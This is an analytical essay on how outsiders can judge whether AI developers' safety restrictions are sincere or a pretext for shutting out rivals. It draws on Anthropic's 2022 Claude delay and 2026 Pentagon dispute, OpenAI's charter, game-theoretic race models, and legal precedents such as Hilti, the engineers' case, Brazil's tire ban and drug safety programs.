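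A sincere developer might well refuse that. Anthropic fears that its models will speed up AI research at companies with poor safeguards, and this danger seems more likely to grow with each model than to pass within two years. In that case, on the figures in the table, both kinds of developer would reject a fixed date and accept a single outside finding. A short term that requires a new outside finding for each renewal would still separate them. Anthropic could offer to drop the research restriction at the end of each two-year term, or a shorter one given how fast models change, unless an evaluator it had not chosen found that its newest model would still give careless developers substantial help that they couldn't get elsewhere.

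## Giving up revenue, lead time or legal rights

A developer can also point to something valuable it has given up, such as a contract, a head start over its rivals or the right to enforce a patent. Unlike self-application, outside review and expiry dates, giving something up does not change the restriction itself. Outsiders tend to find such losses more convincing than promises but can easily misread them.

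### What a loss proves

A developer that turns down money shows that it values something else more. That may be safety, its reputation with other customers, the loyalty of its staff, its politics or a lower risk of lawsuits.

A loss is informative about exclusion only if an excluding developer would have refused to bear it. When a restriction shuts out no rival, the competitive gain *C* is zero, and such a developer would not give up a single sale to keep it. When a restriction does shut out rivals, outsiders have to compare the loss *K* with *C* and with *B*, the worth of being believed. They learn only that the developer values the safety benefit at more than

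*K* − *C* − *B*.

Suppose a restriction loses a developer 10 in sales but brings a competitive gain of 8 and goodwill worth 5. The developer gains 3 overall, so the lost sales are not evidence that the restriction is about safety. If the goodwill were worth only 1, the developer would lose 1 overall, and it would have to value the safety benefit at more than that to keep the restriction.

### Holding back Claude in 2022

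Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude followed in March 2023.

In a case study of language model releases in its 2023 report, CSET interpreted Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as a costly signal. CSET argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the hasty corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to prompt among its competitors. CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. Amodei has since said that the decision lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

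Anthropic's delay is good evidence that it wasn't trying to exclude rivals, because a company doesn't hurt its rivals by withholding its own product, and here the delay left the market open to one of them. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic was concerned about safety, because hardly anyone in the summer of 2022 knew how much a chatbot could earn. Even OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview. Only the loss Anthropic expected is evidence of its motive, and it may have expected to lose far less than it did.

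A company can also have selfish reasons to let someone else go first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, analyze when companies deploy AI that may turn out to be unsafe, and find that a company may delay its entry to take advantage of its rivals' experiments. By waiting, it learns from their products how users, hackers and regulators will react.

Anthropic could also stop holding back whenever it liked. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models that it described as at the frontier, beginning with Claude 3 Opus. It could reply that holding back achieved less once other companies were racing anyway. Even so, the delay is mainly evidence of what the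 company was like in 2022.

The length of a delay is a poor measure of how much it improved safety. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who co-wrote the CSET report, called OpenAI's training pause in the summer of 2026 a positive sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. A company that meets a demanding standard in two weeks has done more for safety than one that waits six months and changes nothing, although the second has given up more of its lead.

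### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In 2026 Anthropic accepted a more foreseeable loss. Its contracts with the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

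President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) notes that the government normally reserves this authority for foreign adversaries, and that the decision put a $200 million contract at risk.

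Anthropic's executives described much larger losses when the company sued. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their estimates:

- Anthropic expected to lose more than $150 million a year in current and expected Defense Department business immediately.
- Its public sector business, expected to bring in more than $500 million a year, could shrink substantially or disappear if defense contractors cut ties.
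- One partner had already switched to a rival's model, which eliminated more than $100 million in expected revenue.
- Negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million had run into trouble.
- In all, the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

These were forecasts by a company that had to convince a court it was suffering serious harm. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) had told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Both could be true because the largest estimate allowed for customers who would read the government's order more broadly than its wording required. LightSource reports that Anthropic's revenue was then running at nearly $20 billion a year. The immediate loss of defense business was therefore less than 1% of revenue, while a loss of $2 billion would have been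 about 10%.

Anthropic also gained customers. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the day after the company lost its contract, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that more than a million people signed up every day that week. Some of them might have come anyway, because Anthropic had attacked OpenAI in a Super Bowl advertisement in early February, when Claude was about 42nd among free iPhone apps (KQ2). But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% on the Saturday after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which suggests that the dispute itself mattered to many people.

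The new users may have been worth as much as the lost defense business. At $20 a month, 625,000 subscribers, or about 9% of seven million new users, would replace $150 million a year. But new subscriptions could not have replaced billions of dollars, and Anthropic had refused before it could see how the public would respond.

The restriction limited what a customer could do and did not shut out any rival. It even helped one rival. Within hours of the government's announcement, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic in classified military systems. Since *C* was zero or below, a developer trying to exclude rivals would have accepted the Pentagon's terms. The refusal is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic was not using this restriction to hold back competitors, though few people had suspected that it was.

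It is less certain what Anthropic valued instead. The limit on autonomous weapons is partly about safety, because a model may choose the wrong target, but the limit on surveillance is mainly about civil liberties. Anthropic may also have worried about losing staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported the company in a court brief, so opposition to the Pentagon's terms evidently extended beyond Anthropic's own researchers.

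The refusal is also weak evidence about the motive for the Fable restriction, which does affect rivals. A company that is willing to lose money over one principle is somewhat more likely to have others, but it can still use a different restriction to exclude competitors.

The dispute continues in two courts because the government relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of them was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority wrote that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. On 13 October Anthropic asked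 the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

Anthropic may keep losing business whatever the courts decide. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026) reports that the company warned in its share prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, though companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a directive of 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit government use of their technology. Any developer that keeps such limits can now expect to lose government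 business, so keeping them is better evidence of conviction than it was in 2025.

### Giving up the competitive gain itself

A developer accused of using a safety restriction to shut out competitors can answer more directly by giving up the competitive advantage it gains from the restriction. Outsiders learn more from this if the developer could have kept both the restriction and the advantage.

In the first numerical example, a restriction costs 3 and brings a competitive gain of 4. The sincere developer values the safety benefit at 5, and the excluding developer values it at 1. Either developer loses 4 if it volunteers to give up the gain while keeping the restriction. Both will volunteer if being believed is worth more than 4 to them, and neither will if it is worth less. Volunteering therefore doesn't show which developer is sincere, just as burning the same amount of money wouldn't.

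Now suppose a regulator allows the restriction only if the developer gives up the gain. The sincere developer keeps the restriction, since 5 is more than 3. The excluding developer would be paying for a restriction it has no use for, so it drops the restriction as long as being believed is worth less than 2.

A voluntary commitment can still distinguish a sincere developer from an insincere one if the commitment itself improves safety, because only the sincere developer values that improvement. The classic example is Volvo, which introduced the modern three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent for free. Volvo gave up royalties and an exclusive selling point. That would be a smaller sacrifice for a company that wanted fewer people to die in any make of car than for one interested only in sales, because the first company would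 value the lives saved in its competitors' cars.

The evidence about Volvo's motive is still imperfect. Many carmakers of the time doubted that safety sold cars, so Volvo may have expected only small royalties, and it has profited from its reputation for safety ever since. But passengers in other companies' cars got the belt regardless of Volvo's motive.

An AI developer could license its safeguards in the same way. Besides publishing safety techniques, Anthropic could supply working classifiers and monitoring software for free, and lift the Fable restriction for any developer that used them properly, as judged by an independent tester. If a developer's aim was to keep competitors out, this would take away most of what it wanted from the restriction. A developer sincerely concerned with safety would lose some of its lead but gain more careful competitors. It might reasonably ask for a confidential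 license, because people who can study a classifier can learn to evade it.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a much larger promise in its charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It suggests that a typical trigger for this promise would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

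Keeping this promise should be worse for an insincere developer, which would lose its whole business, than for a sincere one, which would at least see AGI built more safely. But an insincere developer can still gain from making the promise if it will probably never have to keep it. If it would lose 100 by keeping the promise and gain 9 by being believed, it will make the promise whenever it thinks the chance of having to keep it is below 9%.

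OpenAI has good reason to think the chance is low. It decides for itself whether another project shares its values and is close enough to success, and the charter gives no outsider a right to enforce the promise. OpenAI has never publicly said that a rival meets the conditions. It also had less to lose in 2018, when it was a nonprofit laboratory without a major commercial product. Today it has investors and a large business, so the promise would mean much more if the company renewed it now and let an independent panel decide when it applied.

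### Bonds that a developer forfeits

A developer could make such a promise more believable by posting a bond, a deposit it would lose if it broke the promise, like the escrow that Patell and Guest suggest for governments. In the earlier example, the developer promised not to use its model for research that it barred others from doing. Keeping the promise meant giving up research worth 12, but the sincere developer gained 9 from being believed and valued the avoided risk at 7, so it ended up 4 better off.

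Suppose an inspector catches cheating 60% of the time and wrongly accuses an honest developer 10% of the time. Suppose too that a cheater keeps the benefit of being believed even if the inspector catches it later, perhaps because a law it wanted has already passed. With a deposit of *D*, an excluding developer that promises and then cheats can expect

9 − 0.6*D*,

which is negative when *D* is above 15. A sincere developer that keeps its promise can expect

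4 − 0.1*D*,

which is positive when *D* is below 40. Any deposit between 15 and 40 therefore attracts only the sincere developer.

The bond has to cover a promise that a developer trying to exclude rivals would want to break. A bond guaranteeing the Fable restriction itself would be useless, because a developer that profits from keeping rivals out would gladly keep the restriction anyway. The forfeited money should not go to rivals, because they would then gain from making false accusations.

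*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a similar choice, in which developers give up speed instead of money. Two teams race to build an AI system for a large prize. A team that skips precautions moves *s* times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. The teams do better overall by taking precautions when the probability of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*, but they tend to take them without outside pressure only when it is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If skipping precautions makes a team 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%.

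Punishing all risk-taking would also slow projects whose risk is low enough to be worth taking. Han and colleagues instead model a system in which each team chooses whether to pledge to be safe, and only teams that break a pledge are punished. This produces good outcomes in every kind of short race they consider. Teams in the model can make the pledge and then ignore it, as an insincere developer would, so the result depends on someone catching and punishing those that do.

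### Paying those shut out

A developer could also compensate the companies it shuts out, though the amount matters. In the earlier example, the safety rule raised the leader's costs by 2 and its rival's by 5. The increase in the rival's costs was worth 31.7 to the leader but cost the rival 60, so compensating the rival in full would take more than the leader gained from that increase.

If the leader had to pay its rival 31.7 to keep the rule, the payment would cancel its competitive gain. As with the public fund, its support would then show that it valued the safety benefit at more than 24.9. If it had to pay the full 60, it would support the rule only if it valued the benefit at more than 53.2. Full compensation would be fairer to the rival, but many sincere developers would then not support the rule.

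If compensation rises with the number of harmless projects a restriction blocks, it costs a developer more when its real aim is to exclude competitors. That developer could reduce its bill by narrowing the restriction, as a sincere developer can, but it would lose some of its advantage with each project it let through. For example, a start-up with a harmless chatbot might receive money or free computing time for each month that the classifier kept it from using Fable for ordinary engineering.

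Paying compensation creates practical problems. Some people would set up companies just to claim it, and a careless laboratory could spend the money on another supplier's model. Direct payments between competitors could also look like an illegal agreement to stay out of a market. A public fund, paid for by the developer and run by someone independent, would avoid some of these problems.

### When going slower pays

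A company in a dangerous race may profit from a promise to slow down even if it doesn't care about safety, so the promise may not be a sacrifice.

UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by the political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. Companies in the model divide their resources between speed and safety. They expect an enormous reward for building AGI first, and a catastrophe would hurt all of them no matter who caused it. Each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed as the number of companies grows. They may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because they would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway and might as well try to win.

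If one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors respond by slowing down, and every company can end up better off. A simplified example with two companies shows why. The winner gets 100, but both get nothing if there is a disaster. They are equally likely to win if they move at the same speed, but if one is faster, it wins 60% of the time.

| Choices | Chance of disaster | Company A's expected gain | Company B's expected gain |
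|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 40% | 30 | 30 |
| A goes slowly, B races | 30% | 28 | 42 |
| Both go slowly | 10% | 45 | 45 |

If A expects B to race, A does better by racing too, because its expected gain is 30 instead of 28. But if A can prove that it will go slowly, B prefers to go slowly as well, because it then expects to gain 45 instead of 42. A's promise raises its own expected gain from 30 to 45, so a company that cared only about money would make it. Outsiders therefore learn almost nothing about A's motive from the promise, even though it reduces the chance of disaster from 40% to 10%.

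The result depends on how much B gains by racing while A goes slower. If a racing company beat a slower one 70% of the time, B would expect to gain 49 from racing and would race anyway. A's promise would then reduce A's expected gain from 30 to 21 and the chance of disaster only from 40% to 30%. The promise would be much better evidence that A cares about safety, because a company would make it only if it valued that smaller reduction in risk at more than 9.

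In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race between two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant rate. When the more capable company gets ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies care only about profit, and developing AI costs them nothing.

Suppose that racing at full speed makes both companies' profits grow by 20% a year, and that safety research advances at half that speed. If the companies keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 10% a year without any risk of disaster. Racing adds 10 percentage points of growth, so if it also brings a disaster risk of more than about 10% a year, both companies would be better off keeping pace. Even then, they may race because each fears that the other will. Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies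 race when the risk is low, may either race or slow down when it is intermediate, and can't both keep racing when it is high.

Companies are less able to sustain a slowdown if they can hide new capabilities for a time, because one of them can build a lead before its rival reacts. An AI developer that lets outsiders measure its unreleased models therefore makes it easier for even selfish competitors to slow down.

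Choi and colleagues are less hopeful about companies that act separately. The advantage of being first can make them deploy AI too early, even when maximizing their joint profit would have led them to deploy at the right time. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, as they largely are for the leading language models.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: companies care less about the distant future, they ignore some of the danger they create for others, and they want to win the contest. A promise to slow down can reduce the pressure to win by making rivals less afraid of falling behind, but it does little about the other two. Society may therefore still want a slower pace than the companies would choose together.

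Under these models, AI companies could have an innocent reason to ask for limits on the whole industry. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that they may want relief from the pressure to cut corners, which they could want without being unusually virtuous or planning to exclude anyone. But a joint slowdown could also protect the leading companies from newcomers, so a company that benefits from its own promise could have either motive.

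A regulator who cares mainly about the danger may still prefer a profitable promise to a costly one. New managers who care nothing about safety have a financial reason to keep a profitable promise, as long as their rivals keep theirs, but not to continue a sacrifice like Anthropic's in 2022.

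## How courts and regulators tell safety from pretext

A regulator who mainly wants to reduce danger may not need to know why a developer restricts its model. Judges often take a similar view, partly because motives are hard to prove and partly because a rival that is shut out loses the same amount whatever the motive. In 1918, in a case about the Chicago grain exchange, US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that good intentions would not make a harmful restraint on trade legal. He added that evidence of intent was still useful because it could help a court interpret the facts and predict the consequences.

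Competition law, trade law and drug law have all had to deal with companies or governments that cite safety while shutting out competitors. Between them, they rely mostly on four questions about conduct:

- Is there good evidence of the danger?
- Does the restriction apply evenly to everyone who poses the same danger?
- Would a milder restriction protect people as well?
- Did whoever imposed the restriction tell the authorities responsible for the danger?

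A company that is worried about a danger has its own reasons to gather evidence, treat similar risks alike and alert officials. If it has done none of these, outsiders have good reason to doubt that its restriction is about safety. A good record proves less, because a company with careful lawyers can compile one while using a real danger to exclude competitors.

### Hilti's nail guns

Hilti, a Liechtenstein company, was Europe's largest maker of nail guns that use a small explosive cartridge to drive nails into building materials. The cartridges came in plastic strips, which Hilti had patented. Eurofix and Bauco, two smaller companies in Britain, made nails that fit Hilti's guns, but builders who bought those nails still needed Hilti's strips.

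Both companies complained to the European Commission that Hilti was trying to drive them out of the market. The Court of First Instance's *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991) describes how. Hilti refused to sell some customers cartridge strips unless they also bought its nails, and it gave smaller discounts to those who bought nails elsewhere. It got its Dutch distributor to stop supplying strips to Eurofix. It would not honor the guarantee on a gun that had fired another company's nails. When British patent law obliged it to license the strips, it demanded about six times the fee that an official eventually set. In 1987 the Commission fined Hilti 6 million ECU, the euro's predecessor.

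Hilti admitted most of this but said it had acted for safety. It produced technical reports on defects in the rivals' nails, and opinions from legal experts that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to people who use its tools. It also conceded that its conduct had not been the least restrictive way to protect them.

The Commission answered that Hilti had never complained to the authorities about the rival nails' safety or advertising in all the years they were on sale in Britain. Hilti had never written to either rival about the problem or taken basic steps to warn the users it said were in danger, and it had told its salespeople not to put criticism of the rival nails in writing. Even if the nails were worse than Hilti's, they were safe enough for many jobs, so the evidence could not justify keeping them out of Hilti's guns altogether.

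The court upheld the fine, and the European Court of Justice dismissed Hilti's further appeal in 1994. Hilti's only explanation for not going to the authorities was that doing so would have hurt its rivals, Eurofix and Bauco, more than what it did instead. The judges rejected this because the rivals would have lost nothing they had a right to if officials had banned the nails as dangerous. They added that Hilti "would have had great difficulty in persisting in its allegations" if officials had disagreed with it.

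The second possibility explains why Hilti's silence was informative. Suppose an official ban on the rival nails would have been worth 10 to Hilti, and Hilti would have lost 20 if officials had found the nails safe, because it could no longer have used safety as a reason. If Hilti thought its evidence had an 80% chance of convincing officials, it would have expected to gain 4 by complaining (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20), but at 30% it would have expected to lose 11. According to the Commission, Hilti recognized that its criticism might not withstand impartial scrutiny in court.

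Hilti's failure to complain to the authorities was stronger evidence about its motives than a complaint would have been. An official ban would have excluded its rivals just as thoroughly as Hilti's own measures, so a company that only wanted to exclude them would also have complained if it thought it could win. A complaint shows that a company believes its evidence, but not what it would do without the competitive gain.

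The court held that a dominant company should not itself eliminate products that it regards, "rightly or wrongly", as dangerous when the law already punishes the sale of dangerous products and gives officials the power to act. The court therefore did not have to decide whether Hilti's safety concerns were sincere.

There were milder rules that dealt with the danger directly and left Hilti's rivals in business. The rivals' licenses to make cartridge strips required them to take reasonable precautions to make the strips safe and suitable for Hilti's guns, according to a clause quoted in a footnote to the European Commission's decision (1987). Hilti also promised in 1987 to honor its guarantee when customers used other companies' supplies of matching quality.

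### Safety as a defense in American law

American judges have been even less willing to accept safety as a reason for limiting competition. The best-known case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that clients would otherwise choose the cheapest engineer, who would cut corners and endanger the public.

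The Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American competition law. It did not ask whether the engineers were sincere or whether cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and an industry that disagreed had to ask Congress for an exception. The justices also noted that the ban was broad, covering simple projects as well as complicated ones, and expert clients as well as inexperienced ones.

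The ruling still allows competitors to work together on safety. Companies that agree on how to test a product may make the product better, a benefit competition law recognizes. They run into legal trouble when the safety benefit is supposed to come from competing less.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, which has three steps. The challenger must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies must then show a benefit that the law recognizes, such as a better product. If they do, the challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive alternative would achieve the same benefit.

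The last step can show that a rule is broader than its benefit requires. But in a 2021 case about limits on payments to college athletes, the Supreme Court warned judges not to apply it too strictly, saying that businesses do not have to use anything like the least restrictive means of reaching a legitimate goal. Someone can always think of a slightly milder rule afterward, so the existence of one is poor evidence of bad faith.

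A company acting alone has more freedom. American law generally lets it choose its customers unless it has, or is close to gaining, a monopoly. European law puts extra duties only on dominant companies, such as Hilti, which had 70 to 80% of the market for nails that fit its guns.

### Whether AI developers may agree to pause

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) explains why the company's lawyers might advise against a joint pause. Such a pause is formally an agreement among competitors not to make or release products. Courts usually condemn such limits on output *per se*, without considering any justification. Even under the rule of reason, the engineers' case suggests that judges might refuse to count safety as a benefit.

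The legal risk of a pause depends on how developers arrange it. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when one fails. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. Developers could instead each sign a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement among the developers, but one company's failure still holds back another's products. A formal agreement carries the most risk.

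Binding commitments, notices to the other companies, inspections and penalties for cheating would help convince outsiders that a developer meant to pause, but they would also help an antitrust plaintiff prove that competitors had made a deal. A developer's refusal to sign a binding pause is therefore poor evidence of insincerity while the law remains unclear. The same problem could affect OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the charter also promises to assist the other project, which would probably require an agreement with it.

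On 12 September, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and suggested the government issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman didn't think the companies needed to wait for an exemption before starting work. Within a week, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argued that the chief executives' public endorsements of Amodei's essay were part of an illegal agreement, and that slower development would make their subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Judges normally want more proof of an agreement than several executives saying similar things in public, so the plaintiffs may have trouble proving one.

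Officials were suspicious too. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the companies wanted barriers to entry that would protect their position, though he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. By October the Trump administration was describing the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside the government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

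Ferguson's combination is weaker evidence of pretext than it seems. A sincere developer could want both, because legislation is slow and the companies would need legal protection to talk in the meantime. The terms they would accept are more informative. Amodei wrote that officials would not need to take part in the conversations. A developer interested only in safety should be willing to have an official in the room, publish a record with the dangerous details removed, and avoid discussing prices and customers. One that hoped to divide up the market would be much less willing to accept those terms.

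Most specialists seem to favor clearer guidance over an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about this in November. Most opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that the agencies should weigh lost competition against safety at all. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

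Such guidance has a precedent. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department announced that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyberattacks, according to Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024). Developers can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan, which it gives in a *business review letter*. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and were working on an update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

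Guidance on sharing information would not settle whether developers may jointly stop work. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, but it does not cover agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses tied to specific dangers, through a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review. This seems better than a general exemption because it would protect a joint pause only while the companies could identify the danger that justified it.

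### Brazil's ban on retreaded tires

Governments that restrict imports for health reasons are often suspected of protecting their own producers. World Trade Organization rules let them restrict trade when necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Sutrisno divides the test of necessity into three parts: the aim must be legitimate, the restriction must contribute to it, and there must be no less restrictive alternative reasonably available. A government that passes this test still may not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries in the same conditions, or use it as "a disguised restriction on international trade".

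A dispute over Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tires shows how a restriction can pass the first test and fail the second. A retreaded tire is a used tire with a new tread, and it wears out sooner than a new one. Brazil imposed the ban because old tires collect water in which mosquitoes breed, spreading dengue and malaria, and because burning tires releases poisonous smoke. The ban cut European producers' sales of retreads to Brazil from more than 7,800 tonnes in 2001 to 373 tonnes in 2004, according to Tyrepress' *WTO Rules Brazil Must Allow Retread Imports* (2007).

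In December 2007 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, accepted that Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tires could be necessary, as USTR's *Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres* records. The European side had proposed better collection and disposal of old tires instead. The judges found that some of these measures were already part of Brazil's policy and that the others were too costly or risky to replace the ban.

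But the ban had two gaps. Brazil still admitted retreads from its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, because a Mercosur tribunal had ruled against it. Brazilian courts had also let domestic companies import used tires and retread them, although mosquitoes can breed in a European tire just as easily after it is retreaded in Brazil. According to InforMEA, a United Nations website on environmental treaties, the Appellate Body ruled that because of both gaps, Brazil had applied the ban in a way that was arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and a disguised restriction on trade.

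A lower panel had asked how many tires came in through each gap in Brazil's import ban, and had excused the Mercosur exception because the numbers were small. The Appellate Body asked instead whether the reason for each gap was related to health. Brazil had made the Mercosur exception to obey a tribunal. That was a respectable reason, and nobody had to believe Brazil was acting in bad faith, but it didn't explain why a retreaded tire from Uruguay would be safer than one from Europe.

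In 2009 Brazil said it had complied by refusing import licenses for used and retreaded tires from every country, rather than by admitting European retreads. An uneven restriction can thus be made even by lifting it or by extending it to those it exempts, and extending it may be better for safety.

A separate WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health goes further by requiring governments to avoid arbitrary differences in the level of protection they demand in comparable situations, if these differences lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against Australia for keeping out uncooked Canadian salmon because of fish diseases while letting in bait herring and live ornamental fish, which were at least as risky. An AI developer might likewise exclude competitors because of risks that it accepts from its best customers.

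The agreement also covers poorly understood dangers. A government with too little scientific evidence may act provisionally on what it has, but must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. This suits AI, where a disaster could happen before there is proof of the danger. A developer whose real aim is exclusion would also find this harder to meet than a duty to review alone, because it benefits from uncertainty and would rather not fund research that might end it.

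### Drug companies that refused to sell samples

Some medicines are so dangerous that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them only with a safety program called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The strictest programs control who may prescribe, dispense or receive the medicine. The classic example is thalidomide, which is useful against some cancers but causes severe birth defects.

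These programs gave brand-name companies a way to delay competition. A company that wants to sell a cheaper generic copy has to test it against samples of the original. Normally it can buy them from a wholesaler, but under a strict program it may have to buy from the brand-name company, which can refuse and cite safety. Celgene, which sold thalidomide, fought the generic company Mylan over samples for years before settling Mylan's antitrust suit in 2019.

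When Congress created the REMS drug safety programs in 2007, it forbade companies to use the programs' strictest requirements "to block or delay approval" of a generic, according to Citeline's *The Impact of REMS on Generic Drug Approvals and Drug Competition*. But a generic company had no simple way to enforce the ban, and a brand-name company could always say it was only being careful.

In 2018 the FDA said it had received more than 150 inquiries from generic companies about trouble getting samples. It published a list of about 50 medicines involved, based on these complaints rather than on findings of abuse, and later took the list down.

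The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2017) describes both sides of the dispute over these safety programs. Critics said that generic companies could not complete their applications without samples. Defenders replied that few medicines had such programs, and that the FDA restricted distribution only for medicines it would otherwise have kept off the market. Both were right, because a company can exaggerate a real danger.

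A study for the generic drug industry's trade association, cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that restricted distribution of all kinds cost $5.4 billion a year, of which the federal government paid a third, or $1.8 billion. The Congressional Budget Office later expected a law on samples to save the government nearly $4 billion over ten years, or about $0.4 billion a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a law would take time to work and would not end every delay, but the industry's estimate was probably high.

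Congress passed the CREATES Act in December 2019. It asks very little about motive. For a medicine with a strict safety program, it works like this:

1. The generic company sends the FDA its plan for testing the medicine. The FDA has 120 days to respond, and gives its authorization if the plan protects people well enough.
2. The brand-name company then has 31 days to supply enough of the medicine on ordinary commercial terms. The bill text printed by the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) defines these to include a nondiscriminatory price no higher than the latest wholesale price.
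3. If it doesn't, the generic company can sue. A company that wins gets a court order for the sale and its legal costs, and the court may add a financial penalty, according to the FDA's *Access to Product Samples*. The penalty can be as high as everything the medicine earned during the delay.

For other medicines, the generic company can skip the first step.

The law also removes the innocent reasons for refusing to supply samples. An authorization means the regulator has checked the testing plan. Under the act, supplying samples does not violate the safety program, as the law firm Covington (2020) explains. The act also protects the brand-name company from liability if the generic company handles the medicine carelessly during testing.

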